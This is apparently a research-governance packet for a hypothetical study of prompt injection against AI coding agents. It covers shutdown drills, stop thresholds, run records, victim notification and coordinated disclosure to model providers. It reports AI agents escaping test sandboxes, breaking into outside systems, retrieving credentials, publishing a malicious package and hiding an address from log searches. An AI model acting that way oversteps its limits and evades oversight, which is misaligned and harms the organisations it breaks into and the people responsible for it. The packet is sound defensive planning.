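Runs must halt automatically when monitoring is lost, because nobody can see what the agents are doing. The Vanguard USA reports that the US agencies want operators to have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering, as well as for unintended activity and failed controls. In the invented study, the monitoring program sends the gateway a signal every second. After four missed signals, the gateway cuts the agents' traffic and the harness freezes the machines, whether the program crashed, a connection failed or an agent interfered.

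Halts can also distort the findings. If they interrupt more runs without the defence than with it, they stop some agents that would have leaked the password, and the defence looks less useful than it is. The team counts a halted run as a successful attack if the password had already arrived and as a failed one if not, and reports how many runs it halted in each combination.

### Shutdown drills

In a shutdown drill, the team triggers its own stop conditions and measures what happens. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water, face a similar problem when they plan to cut systems off during a cyberattack. MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing* quotes Matthew Rogers, an industrial control systems expert at CISA, as saying "if you haven't tested it, you don't really know if it's going to work". Rogers added that short, isolated tests can give false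 confidence until operators test the whole system. For the invented study, that means pausing 20 busy sandboxes at once, since a harness that can freeze one idle machine may fail to freeze 20 busy ones.

On the morning of 11 January, before the first run, the team starts 20 sandboxes, each containing a simple script instead of an agent. The scripts start at different moments, and each writes a numbered line every ten seconds to imitate an agent's pace. One script then tries an address outside the allowlist, which should pause its sandbox within five seconds and leave the other 19 running.

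Next, a tester uses the decoy key from an ordinary computer, which should pause everything. The team counts the lines written after the alarm. A five-second delay should produce about 10 lines. If there are 200, the halt took well over a minute, and the team has to find out why before any agent runs.

The tester then resumes the scripts and switches off the monitoring program without telling anyone, to see whether the gateway cuts the traffic by itself. In another drill, the team leader pretends to be unreachable while somebody rings the duty officer. These drills often uncover ordinary faults, such as an old telephone number or a deputy without permission to log in.

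The harness normally destroys each machine when its run ends, which would erase much of the evidence an investigator needs. In the last part of the drill, the team therefore checks that a paused machine still exists an hour later and that its log is complete. The team also cancels one of the temporary keys and confirms that the model provider refuses the next request made with it.

The team repeats the automatic parts of the drill on the two remaining Mondays, and after any change to the harness or gateway.

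### Restarting

The US agencies' practices build on NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), which covers cyber incidents in general. Researchers running a small study can turn the agencies' recovery practices into a sequence of steps.

1. **Preserve the evidence.** The security duty officer copies the paused machines, the logs and the record of blocked actions to the sealed evidence store. She also asks the model provider to keep its own records. The agencies recommend preserving a model's weights too, but only the provider can do that here.
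2. **Revoke credentials.** The team cancels every key the agent could have reached, including any it doesn't appear to have used.
3. **Establish what happened.** People check the important facts in the logs. If they use an AI model to help, it should come from a different family from the agent's, since a related model may make the same mistakes. They also look for signs that other agents did the same thing or had the same opportunity.
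4. **Rebuild.** The team creates new machines from an image whose hash matches the approved one. If the flaw was in that image, rebuilding restores the flaw along with everything else, so the team has to correct it first. It also removes anything the agent left behind to regain access or to communicate with other agents.
5. **Verify the controls.** A member of the security office repeats the full sandbox sheet and the shutdown drill. She then replays the incident.
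6. **Record the decision.** The approver writes down what changed, what risk remains and that she accepts it.

The team can replay the incident without a live agent by using a script to enter the original agent's commands in the rebuilt sandbox, with a server the team controls in place of the outsider's. If the new controls block the commands or halt the run within the maximum delay, as they should, the team knows that they would have caught this incident. A slightly different route could still be open, so the security office also repeats the whole sheet.

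One of the agencies' practices, which applies only to incidents during training, is that recovery must not make future misconduct harder to detect. A developer that penalises a model for a visible escape may teach it to hide the next one. The invented team can ignore this practice because it does not train models.

A team can justify restarting a study before it knows why the agent misbehaved if its new controls would work whatever the reason. A firewall that blocks every unlisted address meets this condition, because it works whether or not motivated reasoning caused the misbehaviour. A team whose only remedy is a better-worded prompt is in a weaker position, because it needs to know that the wording caused the problem. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic lifted its pause on external tests on 31 August, while its review was still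 under way. AISI resumed most of its work three weeks before it published its analysis of Mythos 5's reasoning. Both decisions are defensible if the new controls met this condition.

The team needs to know how the agent got out. If nobody can find the route, the team can't show that it is closed, and the study should end.

Anthropic also set conditions for the outside companies that test its models. The companies must use hardened sandboxes without internet access, monitor runs continuously and establish whether each task is possible. Before the test, they must also have the model look for flaws in the environment under close human supervision. The requirement to establish whether tasks are possible matches AISI's experience with its faulty instructions, and meeting it takes little work. In the invented study, a team member completes the programming job by hand inside the sandbox.

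A halted team will feel pressure to restart quickly. The invented study has four spare days before its authorisation expires on 29 January. If repairs take longer, the team should ask for a new time window and accept that a model version may become unavailable in the meantime. A significant change to the sandbox requires a dated amendment to the registration. The team should also report runs from before and after the change separately, in case it affected how the agents behaved.

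### The invented study's stop table

The sums and times below are examples, and another team would have reason to choose different ones.

| Signal | Threshold | Action | Person responsible | Maximum delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gateway blocks an agent's attempt to contact an unlisted address | One attempt | Pause that run automatically | Security duty officer | 5 seconds |
| Traffic gets through to an unlisted address | One connection | Pause all runs automatically | Head of information security | 5 seconds after the connection appears in a log |
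| Somebody or something uses a decoy key | One attempt | Pause all runs and cancel all keys automatically | Head of information security | 5 seconds after the attempt appears in a log |
| An agent contacts a real person, or an outsider complains | One message or complaint | Pause all runs by hand | Security duty officer | 2 minutes after anyone notices |
| A log contains what looks like a real person's data | One record | Pause that run by hand, and all runs if they may share the source | Privacy officer | 2 minutes after anyone notices |
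| The monitoring program stops sending signals | Four missed signals, at one a second | Pause all runs automatically | Security duty officer | 5 seconds after the last signal |
| A run costs too much | $5 | End that run automatically | Team leader | 1 minute |
| The study costs too much | $2,000 | Pause all runs automatically | Head of the computing department | 1 minute |
| A run lasts too long | 60 minutes | End that run automatically | Team leader | 5 seconds |
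| An agent has entered an outsider's system, or has escaped by a route nobody can find | One confirmed case | End the study | Head of information security | The same working day, with all runs already paused |

The person responsible decides what happens after the automatic action, and nobody else may resume the runs. If an agent has reached an outsider, the duty officer also starts the notification plan.

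The first row will probably produce the most work. Coding agents often try to download software packages, and each attempt will pause a run until the duty officer has looked at it. If this happens constantly in the exploratory runs, the team should add the missing packages to the sandbox rather than raise the threshold, because a second attempt might get through.

The second row depends on two sets of records. The gateway's log shows traffic that it passed by mistake, but not traffic that went around it. The team needs the cloud host's network records to see that traffic, and these typically arrive some minutes late. An agent that had bypassed the gateway could continue unseen until then. At 6 actions a minute, a ten-minute delay would allow it 60 actions. The approver should know about this delay when she signs.

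## Records, and notice to outsiders whose systems a test has reached

A team may learn months later of an escape that set off no alarm, perhaps because a supplier announces a flaw or an outsider finds strange entries in a server's log. By then the team will have destroyed its machines and moved on to other work. The packet's records page lists what the team must write down about each run so that it can later identify which runs a fault affected. The notice plan covers what the team does if one of those runs reached somebody else's system.

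### A record for every run

Searching hundreds of transcripts for a configuration error is slow, and the error may not appear in them. The harness therefore also writes a short record of each run in a fixed format that a program can search. The record for one run of the invented study could read as follows.

| Field | Entry for run 274 |
|---|---|
| Model | Provider, exact version name, settings and active safeguards |
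| Harness | Version number and hash |
| Machine image | Image B, with its hash |
| Network rules | Gateway version, and the allowlist as the gateway applied it; connection test passed at 12.09 |
| Approver | Head of information security, who approved image B on 14 January |
| Times | 18 January 2027, 12.10 to 12.53, universal time |
| Tool calls | 251, none blocked; full text in the evidence store |
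| Outside addresses contacted | The model provider's service and the collection server |
| Evidence | Location and hash of the transcript and network logs |

Suppose the cloud host announces in April 2027 that one version of a network driver had a fault. Once a machine had been on for half an hour, the driver could send traffic around a customer's gateway without that traffic appearing in the host's network records. The harness's connection test would have missed the fault because the test runs in the first few seconds after the machine starts.

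The team finds the faulty driver only in image B. It had switched from image A to image B after the first batch on 14 January, to add a missing software package, and to image C after the first batch on 19 January. At 20 runs a batch and three batches a day, image B accounts for

$$40 + 60 + 60 + 20 = 180$$

of the 600 registered runs and none of the exploratory ones. A search by date would have returned all 240 runs from those four days, including 60 that used a sound image.

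The start and end times narrow the search further. If 24 of the 180 runs lasted more than half an hour, the security duty officer and the privacy officer need to open only 24 transcripts. In run 274, they find that the agent wrote a small program that fetched files from an accounting firm's server. The automatic search after testing had missed this because the program assembled the server's address from pieces.

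The record would have helped much less if the fault had been in something it left out, such as the gateway's software. ExecutiveGov reports that participants at NIST's workshop stressed the importance of detailed records of models, agents, infrastructure, identities and third-party dependencies.

The run records contain almost no personal data, so the team can keep them after it deletes the transcripts. If the host made its announcement in August 2027, the team could still identify the 24 runs but couldn't tell which of them had reached an outsider's system. Any published version should leave out the addresses of outsiders' systems, because they could lead attackers to a vulnerable one.

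### Anthropic's search of past runs

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began searching 141,006 past runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and had identified the three incidents by 24 July. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday 27 July.

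In each of the three incidents, a model reached the internet from the test environment, or while interacting with it, and then gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. This happened in six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. The figure excludes runs in which a model reached the internet without gaining such access, so it doesn't measure how often models got out. Anthropic's account gives no figure for those runs, some of which could have been near-misses under the US agencies' later definition. A team planning a similar search should count them as well as the runs that led to unauthorised access.

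The search also didn't produce a complete list of break-ins. Anthropic's July account doesn't include the January incident that the company disclosed in September, so either that run was not among the 141,006 or the search missed it.

By 30 July Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The records were kept for months but didn't help the affected organisations until somebody read them.

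### A contractual right to later evidence

Irregular helped Anthropic carry out its review. A smaller customer might not get the same cooperation, so SC Media's contributor proposes adding two clauses to testing contracts. The first would require the evaluator to tell a customer about any material defect in an environment that the customer's runs used, even if the defect was found during someone else's test. The second would let the customer ask the evaluator to check its past runs against the faulty configuration and report the result. Most existing clauses apply only if something goes wrong in the customer's own test.

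Institutions already ask suppliers for similar notice. *SR-8 Notification Agreements*, a security rule at Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, describes early notice of actual and potential supply-chain compromises as essential. NIST's workshop also identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices.

The SC Media column doesn't estimate the cost. The run records need little storage, since a million of them at 2 kilobytes each would take up about 2 gigabytes. Transcripts and network logs take far more space, and an evaluator that never recorded which build each run used would need staff to reconstruct that history by hand. Admitting a defect also carries legal risk, which might tempt an evaluator to decide that a doubtful defect isn't material. A contract could limit the burden by covering only configurations that the customer's runs used, as the column suggests, and by setting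 an end date, perhaps two years after the test.

Telling one customer about a defect can compromise another's confidentiality. An evaluator can tell a customer that the customer's runs 141 to 320 used a faulty build without mentioning anyone else. But if the evaluator has only two customers and tells one that the defect came to light in another customer's test, it has effectively named the other. Transcripts are more sensitive because they may reveal what an unreleased model can do. Customers should therefore have a right only to an answer about their own runs, and an independent auditor should check the shared records if a customer doubts that answer.

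The invented study has no outside evaluator, but the university could still ask the cloud host to include the first clause in their agreement. The university would then not have to rely on finding the driver announcement by chance.

### The notice plan

The discovery in run 274 triggers the notice plan. According to the National Law Review, the US agencies want operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not its final target. They also want operators to share timelines and transcripts with the affected parties' responders. Neither that summary nor The Vanguard USA's gives a deadline for this, so the team has to set its own. The voluntary times below are examples.

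| Recipient | Sender | Deadline | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accounting firm | Head of information security, by telephone and then in writing | 24 hours after the team has good reason to think an agent reached the firm; at once if the agent may still be active | Times, source addresses, commands, files read or changed, any passwords seen, and a contact for questions |
| Owners of any services the agent used on the way | Security duty officer | The same | Accounts the agent used, and anything it left behind |
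| Model provider and cloud host | Team leader | The same day | The run record, and a request to preserve their logs |
| Authorities named in law | Legal office and privacy officer | The legal deadline | Whatever the law requires |
| Agencies that collect voluntary reports | Head of information security | After any legally required reports | The agent's unsanctioned actions and the likely explanation |
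| The public | University | As soon as publication would not expose the firm to further attack | What happened and what the university has changed, without the firm's name unless it agrees |

Anthropic gave the second kind of notice after Claude published its malicious package: it notified the team that runs PyPI and gave them technical details for recognising the attack.

The first deadline starts at suspicion rather than proof because the firm may be better able to establish what happened. Its logs are independent of the agent's account, and SC Media reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from July's intrusion. The firm may also need to act quickly. TechRadar points out that under the agencies' practice 6.4, operators revoke credentials under their own control, so only the firm can cancel a password taken from its server.

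The team should notify a system's owner if an agent got past an access control or tried to, used a password without permission, or left anything behind, or if the team can't tell whether the agent did any of these. It doesn't need to send a notice when an agent only loaded a public web page, as any visitor might. A security office that received hundreds of notices about page views would soon ignore them.

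IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) describes two borderline examples among OpenAI's Australian cases. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents downloaded material that appears to have been public, but also tried and failed to bypass access controls. At a Victorian health agency, agents used an exposed access key, and OpenAI wasn't sure whether the information should have been accessible. The invented team's rule would require notice in both cases.

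If nobody at the accounting firm answers, the team should try the firm's internet host and then the national cyber security agency. Large companies can also have trouble getting a reply. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third organisation three days after its first attempt.

The firm should receive only the part of the transcript that concerns its server, because the rest might contain another victim's data. That part should be sent through a secure channel.

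Legally required reports serve a different purpose from notice to the victim. A law specifies the authority, the trigger and the deadline, and the authority might not pass the report on to the victim. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, defines incident reporting as formal notification to a designated government body and describes information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. An accounting firm could easily hear nothing through either channel. The firm would still need to know about run 274 even if the law did not require a report.

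Legal review can also delay a notice. Guidance in the National Law Review recommends running investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. The team can send the facts at once and leave its analysis of who was at fault for the lawyers to review.

### The late notice to Australia

OpenAI's breach of the Medicare statistics portal is a hard test of such a plan because the notice was late, badly addressed and partly wrong. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, based on e-mails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament in November. All times are Australian Eastern Standard Time.

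- **19 June, around 4 to 5 a.m.** An OpenAI agent enters the portal.
- **12 August.** By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach, after a review covering billions of runs.
- **10 September, 2.42 a.m.** OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.
- **11 September, 2.12 p.m.** The agency's staff find the e-mail.
- **15 September.** They confirm that the vulnerability exists.

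Other sources support the main dates. OpenAI's statement, quoted by IT-Online, dates the breach to June and its discovery to mid-August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government received no notice until 10 September, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The breach therefore went undetected for up to 54 days, and OpenAI knew about it for at least 29 more days before telling anyone in the Australian government. The total is just under 83 days. TechRadar's figure of 84 may come from counting from 18 June, the US date when the agent got in.

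With a 24-hour deadline, OpenAI would have sent the notice by 13 August, four weeks earlier than it did. OpenAI had a huge number of runs to review and needed time to check its findings, but a provisional notice would have let Services Australia start its own checks in the meantime.

OpenAI also chose a poor channel. It e-mailed an address for cybersecurity tips from the public and described a "security vulnerability", which could make notice of an intrusion look like a routine report of a flaw. The agency's security operations centre works around the clock, so a telephone call might have reached an analyst that night. The government was then slow as well. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator didn't hear of the incident until nine days after the e-mail.

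The most serious error was the e-mail's statement that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. OpenAI later said publicly that the model had retrieved credentials. If the agency had relied on the e-mail, it might have left stolen passwords in use. A first notice should therefore distinguish what the team has ruled out from what it hasn't finished checking, and the team should telephone again if a statement turns out to be wrong. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

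TechRadar's other two figures measure different things. The 72 days for the false murder tip run from 18 July to 28 September, when Anthropic discovered the tip. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic told the Philadelphia police on 7 October, which brings the total to 81 days. The four months for Google is how long it took to confirm its model's break-ins. The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare* also dates the break-ins to May but gives no date for Google's notice to the three companies, so the four months can't be used as a notification delay.

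| Event | Time until the developer found it | Further time until it sent notice |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 72 days | 9 days |
| Break-ins found in Anthropic's July review | About three months for the earliest | 3 days |

In all three cases, most of the delay came before the developer knew that a test had reached an outside system. A strict notice deadline would have helped Australia considerably but the other victims only a little. Searching the logs soon after each test would have saved more time.

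### Criticism on behalf of the victims

In TechRadar, Mitiga's co-founder and chief operating officer argues that the US agencies wrote their practices for a handful of AI developers and neglected the organisations that agents break into. He is right about the intended audience. Their monitoring practice also omits the logins and access tokens that an agent uses to act on someone else's system, although it covers the model, harness, host and network. The owner of that system may have the only independent record of what the agent did with those credentials.

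His claim that the document doesn't cover victims is too strong. He cites practice 8.1, under which operators notify affected parties. The agencies also want those parties to receive timelines and transcripts. Had OpenAI followed these practices promptly, Services Australia would have had much of what it needed in August. But the practices are voluntary, so a victim can't insist on them, and they do little to help an organisation detect an agent for itself.

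The contributor's recommendations partly fill this gap. He advises potential victims to keep access logs for longer, search for anything an agent left behind and make sure AI developers can find the right contact. Mitiga is a security vendor and could profit from some of this advice, particularly on monitoring. But publishing a contact costs almost nothing, and the e-mail that waited a day and a half in Canberra is good evidence for having one that somebody checks regularly.

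Victims also need a way to find whoever is running the agent, which was hard for the outsider in AISI's July incident. The US agencies recommend channels for outsiders to report problems. The invented team can give its machines' public internet address a name that leads to a page with the duty officer's telephone number. An accountant who found that address in a server log could then ring someone with the authority to pause every run.

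## Disclosing vulnerabilities to model providers before publication

The disclosure plan, the last document in the packet, covers flaws in the models. The invented study may find some even if every agent stays inside its sandbox. Suppose one model sends out the fake password in 20 of 100 runs. Programmers who use that model may be exposing real passwords in the same way, and only the provider can change the model. If the team published its attack without first warning the provider, criminals would learn of it when the provider did.

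Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw to those who can fix it, and giving them an agreed time to fix it, before publishing it. The practice comes from software security, where researchers and companies argued for decades about how long that time should be.

### Ninety days in software security

Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, has the best-known deadline. It gives the developer 90 days. If users can get a fix within that time, Project Zero publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix appears, so that people have time to install it. Otherwise it publishes on day 90. It can extend the deadline by up to 14 days if the developer commits to releasing a fix in that time. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days.

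Project Zero adopted deadlines because its researchers had let developers choose the publication date for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months while some never came. The delays mattered because attackers regularly find the same flaws independently.

By July 2025, Project Zero had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws before users could get a fix, so developers had met the deadline for the other 95.5%. This isn't a controlled comparison, and developers may have become faster for reasons other than the deadline. Project Zero is also part of Google, and it acknowledges that some companies prioritise its reports over those without a deadline, so a university team can't count on the same attention.

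The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between researchers and companies, has long used a default of 45 days before publication. The international standard on vulnerability disclosure, ISO/IEC 29147, explains how companies should receive reports and publish advisories but does not set a waiting period.

Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced each report within about a week of making it. The announcement names the developer, the product, the report date and the deadline, but gives no technical details (Willis, 2025). It is meant for companies that build products on other developers' software and may not know that a fix is coming. Project Zero was still using both the deadline and the announcement rule in November 2026, when its public list included flaws it had reported to Apple on 30 October with a deadline of 28 January.

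### Where flaws in AI models differ

A conventional software flaw usually works every time, but an attack on a model may not. If an attack succeeds 20% of the time, an engineer who tries it once has an 80% chance of seeing it fail, and one who tries it ten times has an 11% chance of seeing it fail every time. Either engineer might then decide the report is mistaken and close it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies and found that five gave a lack of reproducibility as a reason for excluding some AI flaws.

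Researchers can prevent this misunderstanding by stating in the report how many attempts the provider should make. For 20 successes in 100 runs, the low end of the 95% interval is about 13%. At that success rate, 21 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

The same attack may also work on several companies' models. In his talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) described researchers who had such an attack and didn't know how to report it, except by hunting for individual employees' email addresses. Some academics also wanted to post their findings on Twitter before a rival did.

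A vulnerability may have no complete fix. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that patches for machine-learning flaws often work only partly, and are expensive or make the system perform worse. For example, a provider could stop its coding agent from obeying malicious instructions in files by forbidding it to read files, but the agent would then be of little use.

Many reporting channels exclude harmful content. Piao and colleagues counted how often companies' policies included or excluded each kind of AI flaw.

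| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

These counts are small because only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned AI flaws and 96 had no public reporting channel, but the pattern is still useful when deciding how to word a report. Google excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. The first reason doesn't apply to the invented attack, since one person writes the hostile file and another loses the password. If the team called its finding a jailbreak, the report might be rejected automatically. Calling it "prompt injection that leads to password theft" would be more accurate, and the report would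 be more likely to reach an engineer.

### Two proposals from 2025

In *From bugs to bypasses*, posted on 2 September 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considered how far practice for disclosing software vulnerabilities could apply to bypasses, meaning ways round a model's safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they welcomed OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes and recommended that developers running such programmes define the scope clearly, deal with known weaknesses before launch, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique number.

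They also warned that sorting reports can take a lot of work, and that a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. According to Rowe's summary of the advice in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, a developer needs mature security and disclosure processes before starting a programme, or it may mishandle reported bypasses. Part of the advice came from AISI's experience judging a public contest in attacking AI agents.

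In the post, AISI and the NCSC left the hardest questions open: how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used, how to handle attacks that transfer between models, and how public a programme should be. A team writing a disclosure plan has to answer all three for its own study.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and others, grew out of a 2024 workshop. The participants called for standard flaw reports, AI disclosure programmes and better ways to share reports, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. The paper counts safety problems and other undesirable effects as flaws, as well as security holes. A flaw report could therefore cover a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, even if nobody attacked it.

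Some of the same researchers then built a reporting tool, described in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They first compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Three systems accepted anonymous reports, and nine allowed public disclosure. They found little evidence that AI developers passed reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

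The reporting tool FLARE-AI produces a single machine-readable report and lets the reporter choose who receives it. Only six fields are compulsory. Reporters are asked early on whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, because sending such material as evidence may itself be a crime. If they answer yes, the tool doesn't accept the report and directs them to the proper authorities.

If FLARE-AI works as planned, it could save careful researchers a lot of time, since telling a dozen organisations separately can take a day or more. But when it launched in July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few recipients (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). A team that uses it should ask each recipient to confirm that the report arrived.

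### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accept

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) compared the major developers' channels in August 2026 and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both writers have a stake in the subject, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. The table combines their comparison with the companies' own pages and the two surveys.

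| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional security flaws | Security bug bounty | Public bug bounty, which replaced an older disclosure programme | Bug bounty |
| An agent hijacked by someone else's text | Safety bug bounty, if the attack works reliably | Safety reports, which the company invites | Three of four categories of prompt attack fall within the bounty |
| Jailbreaks | Private bounty for universal jailbreaks on biological risks | Bounty by application for jailbreaks of its safety filters; open, unpaid programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Outside the bounty; feedback button and legal form in the product |
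| Publication | Biology bounty: a non-disclosure agreement covers prompts, outputs, findings and messages | Bounty by application: only with consent, even after a fix. Fable 5 programme: after agreeing the timing | The bounty allows publication |

A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak in biology to $50,000 when it made the bounty an ongoing programme.

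The invented study fits OpenAI's safety bounty best. OpenAI created the bounty for problems that can cause real harm but don't count as security flaws, including agents that hostile text can reliably hijack. Particle News reports that OpenAI expects such attacks to work about half the time. If that threshold is strict, an attack that steals a password in one run out of five would not qualify, though it would still worry a programmer. The team should report the flaw anyway, but not expect a reward.

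Anthropic's reporting programmes might not cover the finding. Its application-only bounty covers jailbreaks of its safety filters, and technical flaws in its information systems are reported elsewhere, but an agent that obeys a hostile file fits neither category. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* is easy to mistake for the relevant document, but it governs flaws that Claude finds in other people's software. A named contact in the provider's permission letter is more reliable than guessing which form to use.

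Google's feedback button is a poor substitute for a report. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried it, they received no acknowledgement and could flag a single bad answer but not describe an attack method. Google has said publicly that it doesn't think disclosure programmes suit jailbreaks, because jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after being given a few examples. Each position may be right for some attacks.

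Response times are the hardest part to compare. Piao and colleagues found that 65% of the policies that mention AI flaws included some commitment on response times, compared with 31% of the others, but such a commitment may cover only the first reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that the public can't see how quickly developers fix jailbreaks, and that developers alone set the timetable. The hypothetical team therefore needs its own deadline.

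The team needs to decide which confidentiality terms it will accept before testing starts. If a team member submitted the finding to a bounty programme that forbids publication without the provider's consent, the provider could block the paper indefinitely, even after fixing the flaw. The agreement might also prevent the team from warning the other two providers. The plan for the invented study therefore excludes any programme with such terms, regardless of the reward.

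### The plan written before testing

The team writes its disclosure plan before the first run and includes the deadline in its request for permission, so that providers know the deadline in advance.

| Item | Entry for the invented study |
|---|---|
| Recipients | The security contact at each provider; CERT/CC if one doesn't reply, or if other companies' agents probably have the same flaw |
| Channel | The provider's secure form or encrypted e-mail, after a telephone call |
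| Severity | The team's own assessment, with its reasons |
| Deadline | 90 days after the team sends the reports, on the same date for all three |
| Extension | Once, by up to 14 days, for a provider that commits in writing to a date for its fix |
| Early release | If somebody is already using the attack, or has published it |
| Retest | 100 runs with the original hostile file and 100 with new wordings |
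| Withheld from the paper | The text of the hostile file, for 30 days after the deadline |

**When to report.** The team waits until testing ends to report a flaw, because a provider that learned of it earlier might change its model during the study. It waits at most three weeks. If the flaw is much worse than expected, or the team sees signs that someone is using it, the team reports it the same day, even if this damages the study's results.

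Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need vulnerability reports to identify the model, its version, how the reporter reached it and from which location. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. For the invented study, each report also gives the settings, the programming job, the hostile file, the number of runs and successes, one complete transcript, the number of attempts needed to reproduce the result, and the publication date. Recipients consider publication plans critical when deciding what to fix first, but among the 12 systems, only CERT/CC's and Google's forms asked about them.

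Each provider receives its own results and learns that other companies' models have the same weakness, without their names.

The team sends the hostile file in an encrypted archive and puts a warning in the covering message. A provider may use an AI model to sort incoming reports, and that model could follow the instructions in the file.

Anthropic is developing a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. According to Quartz (2026), it scores how much ability the attacker gains, how broad that gain is, how easy the jailbreak is to weaponise, and how easy it is to discover. SecurityBrief UK reports that a jailbreak counts as severe only if it goes beyond what is already widely available or makes a harmful task substantially easier.

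The scale suits requests for help with hacking, but it would probably understate the severity of the invented flaw, because the programmer may lose an account even though the thief who receives the password learns no new skill. The team's assessment therefore describes the harm to the victim. An attacker needs to place one text file where an agent will read it, and in about one run in five obtains whatever password the agent can see.

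Conferences add conditions that change from year to year. In recent calls for papers, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has considered notifying the affected company 45 to 90 days before publication consistent with researchers' ethical duties. Researchers may submit a paper before they tell the company, but the paper must explain what they have done or will do about the flaw. USENIX Security has required each submission to discuss ethics. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has a checklist item on safeguards for releasing risky models and data, but it doesn't specify when researchers should tell a provider about an attack.

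The team should copy the current rules of its chosen conference into the packet and treat posting the paper online as publication. It should also leave the hostile file out of the submitted version, because several strangers will read that version during the embargo.

### Ninety days with three providers

Suppose that, without the team's defence, the attack succeeds in 20 of 100 runs on provider A's model, 12 on B's and 9 on C's. The team spends two days checking its logs after testing ends, then sends its reports on Wednesday 3 February 2027.

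| Day | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 February | The team sends three reports; A and C acknowledge them |
| 7 | 10 February | B hasn't replied, so the team telephones and also uses B's public form |
| 12 | 15 February | C replies that its agent behaved as designed and that it plans no change |
| 14 | 17 February | The team asks CERT/CC to contact B |
| 47 | 22 March | A releases a new version of its model |
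| 62–65 | 6–9 April | The team retests A's model |
| 76 | 20 April | Last day to request an extension; all three providers receive the parts of the draft that concern them |
| 90 | 4 May | The team publishes the paper without the hostile file |
| 120 | 3 June | The team publishes the hostile file |

B's silence may be deliberate, or it may have an innocent cause, such as a report in the wrong inbox or a large backlog. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers ignore some reports because a written record of a risk could help someone who later sues them. This motive is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence that it explains any particular silence. In their own example, Barton-Cooper sent xAI, now SpaceXAI, a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

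The team can't tell which explanation is right, so it follows the same steps whichever it is. It tries another way of reaching B after a week and contacts CERT/CC after two. Carnegie Mellon University says CERT/CC can arrange disclosure with every affected developer and assign a public reference number, so that other companies can recognise the flaw. CERT/CC's default 45-day disclosure period would end on 3 April, a month before the team's own deadline, so the team has to agree the later date with CERT/CC at the start. The paper then records when the team contacted B and that B didn't answer.

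If B replied on 14 April and promised a fix for 13 May, the team would grant the extension and hold back the whole paper until then, because publishing A's and C's results on 4 May would reveal the attack while B was still trying to stop it.

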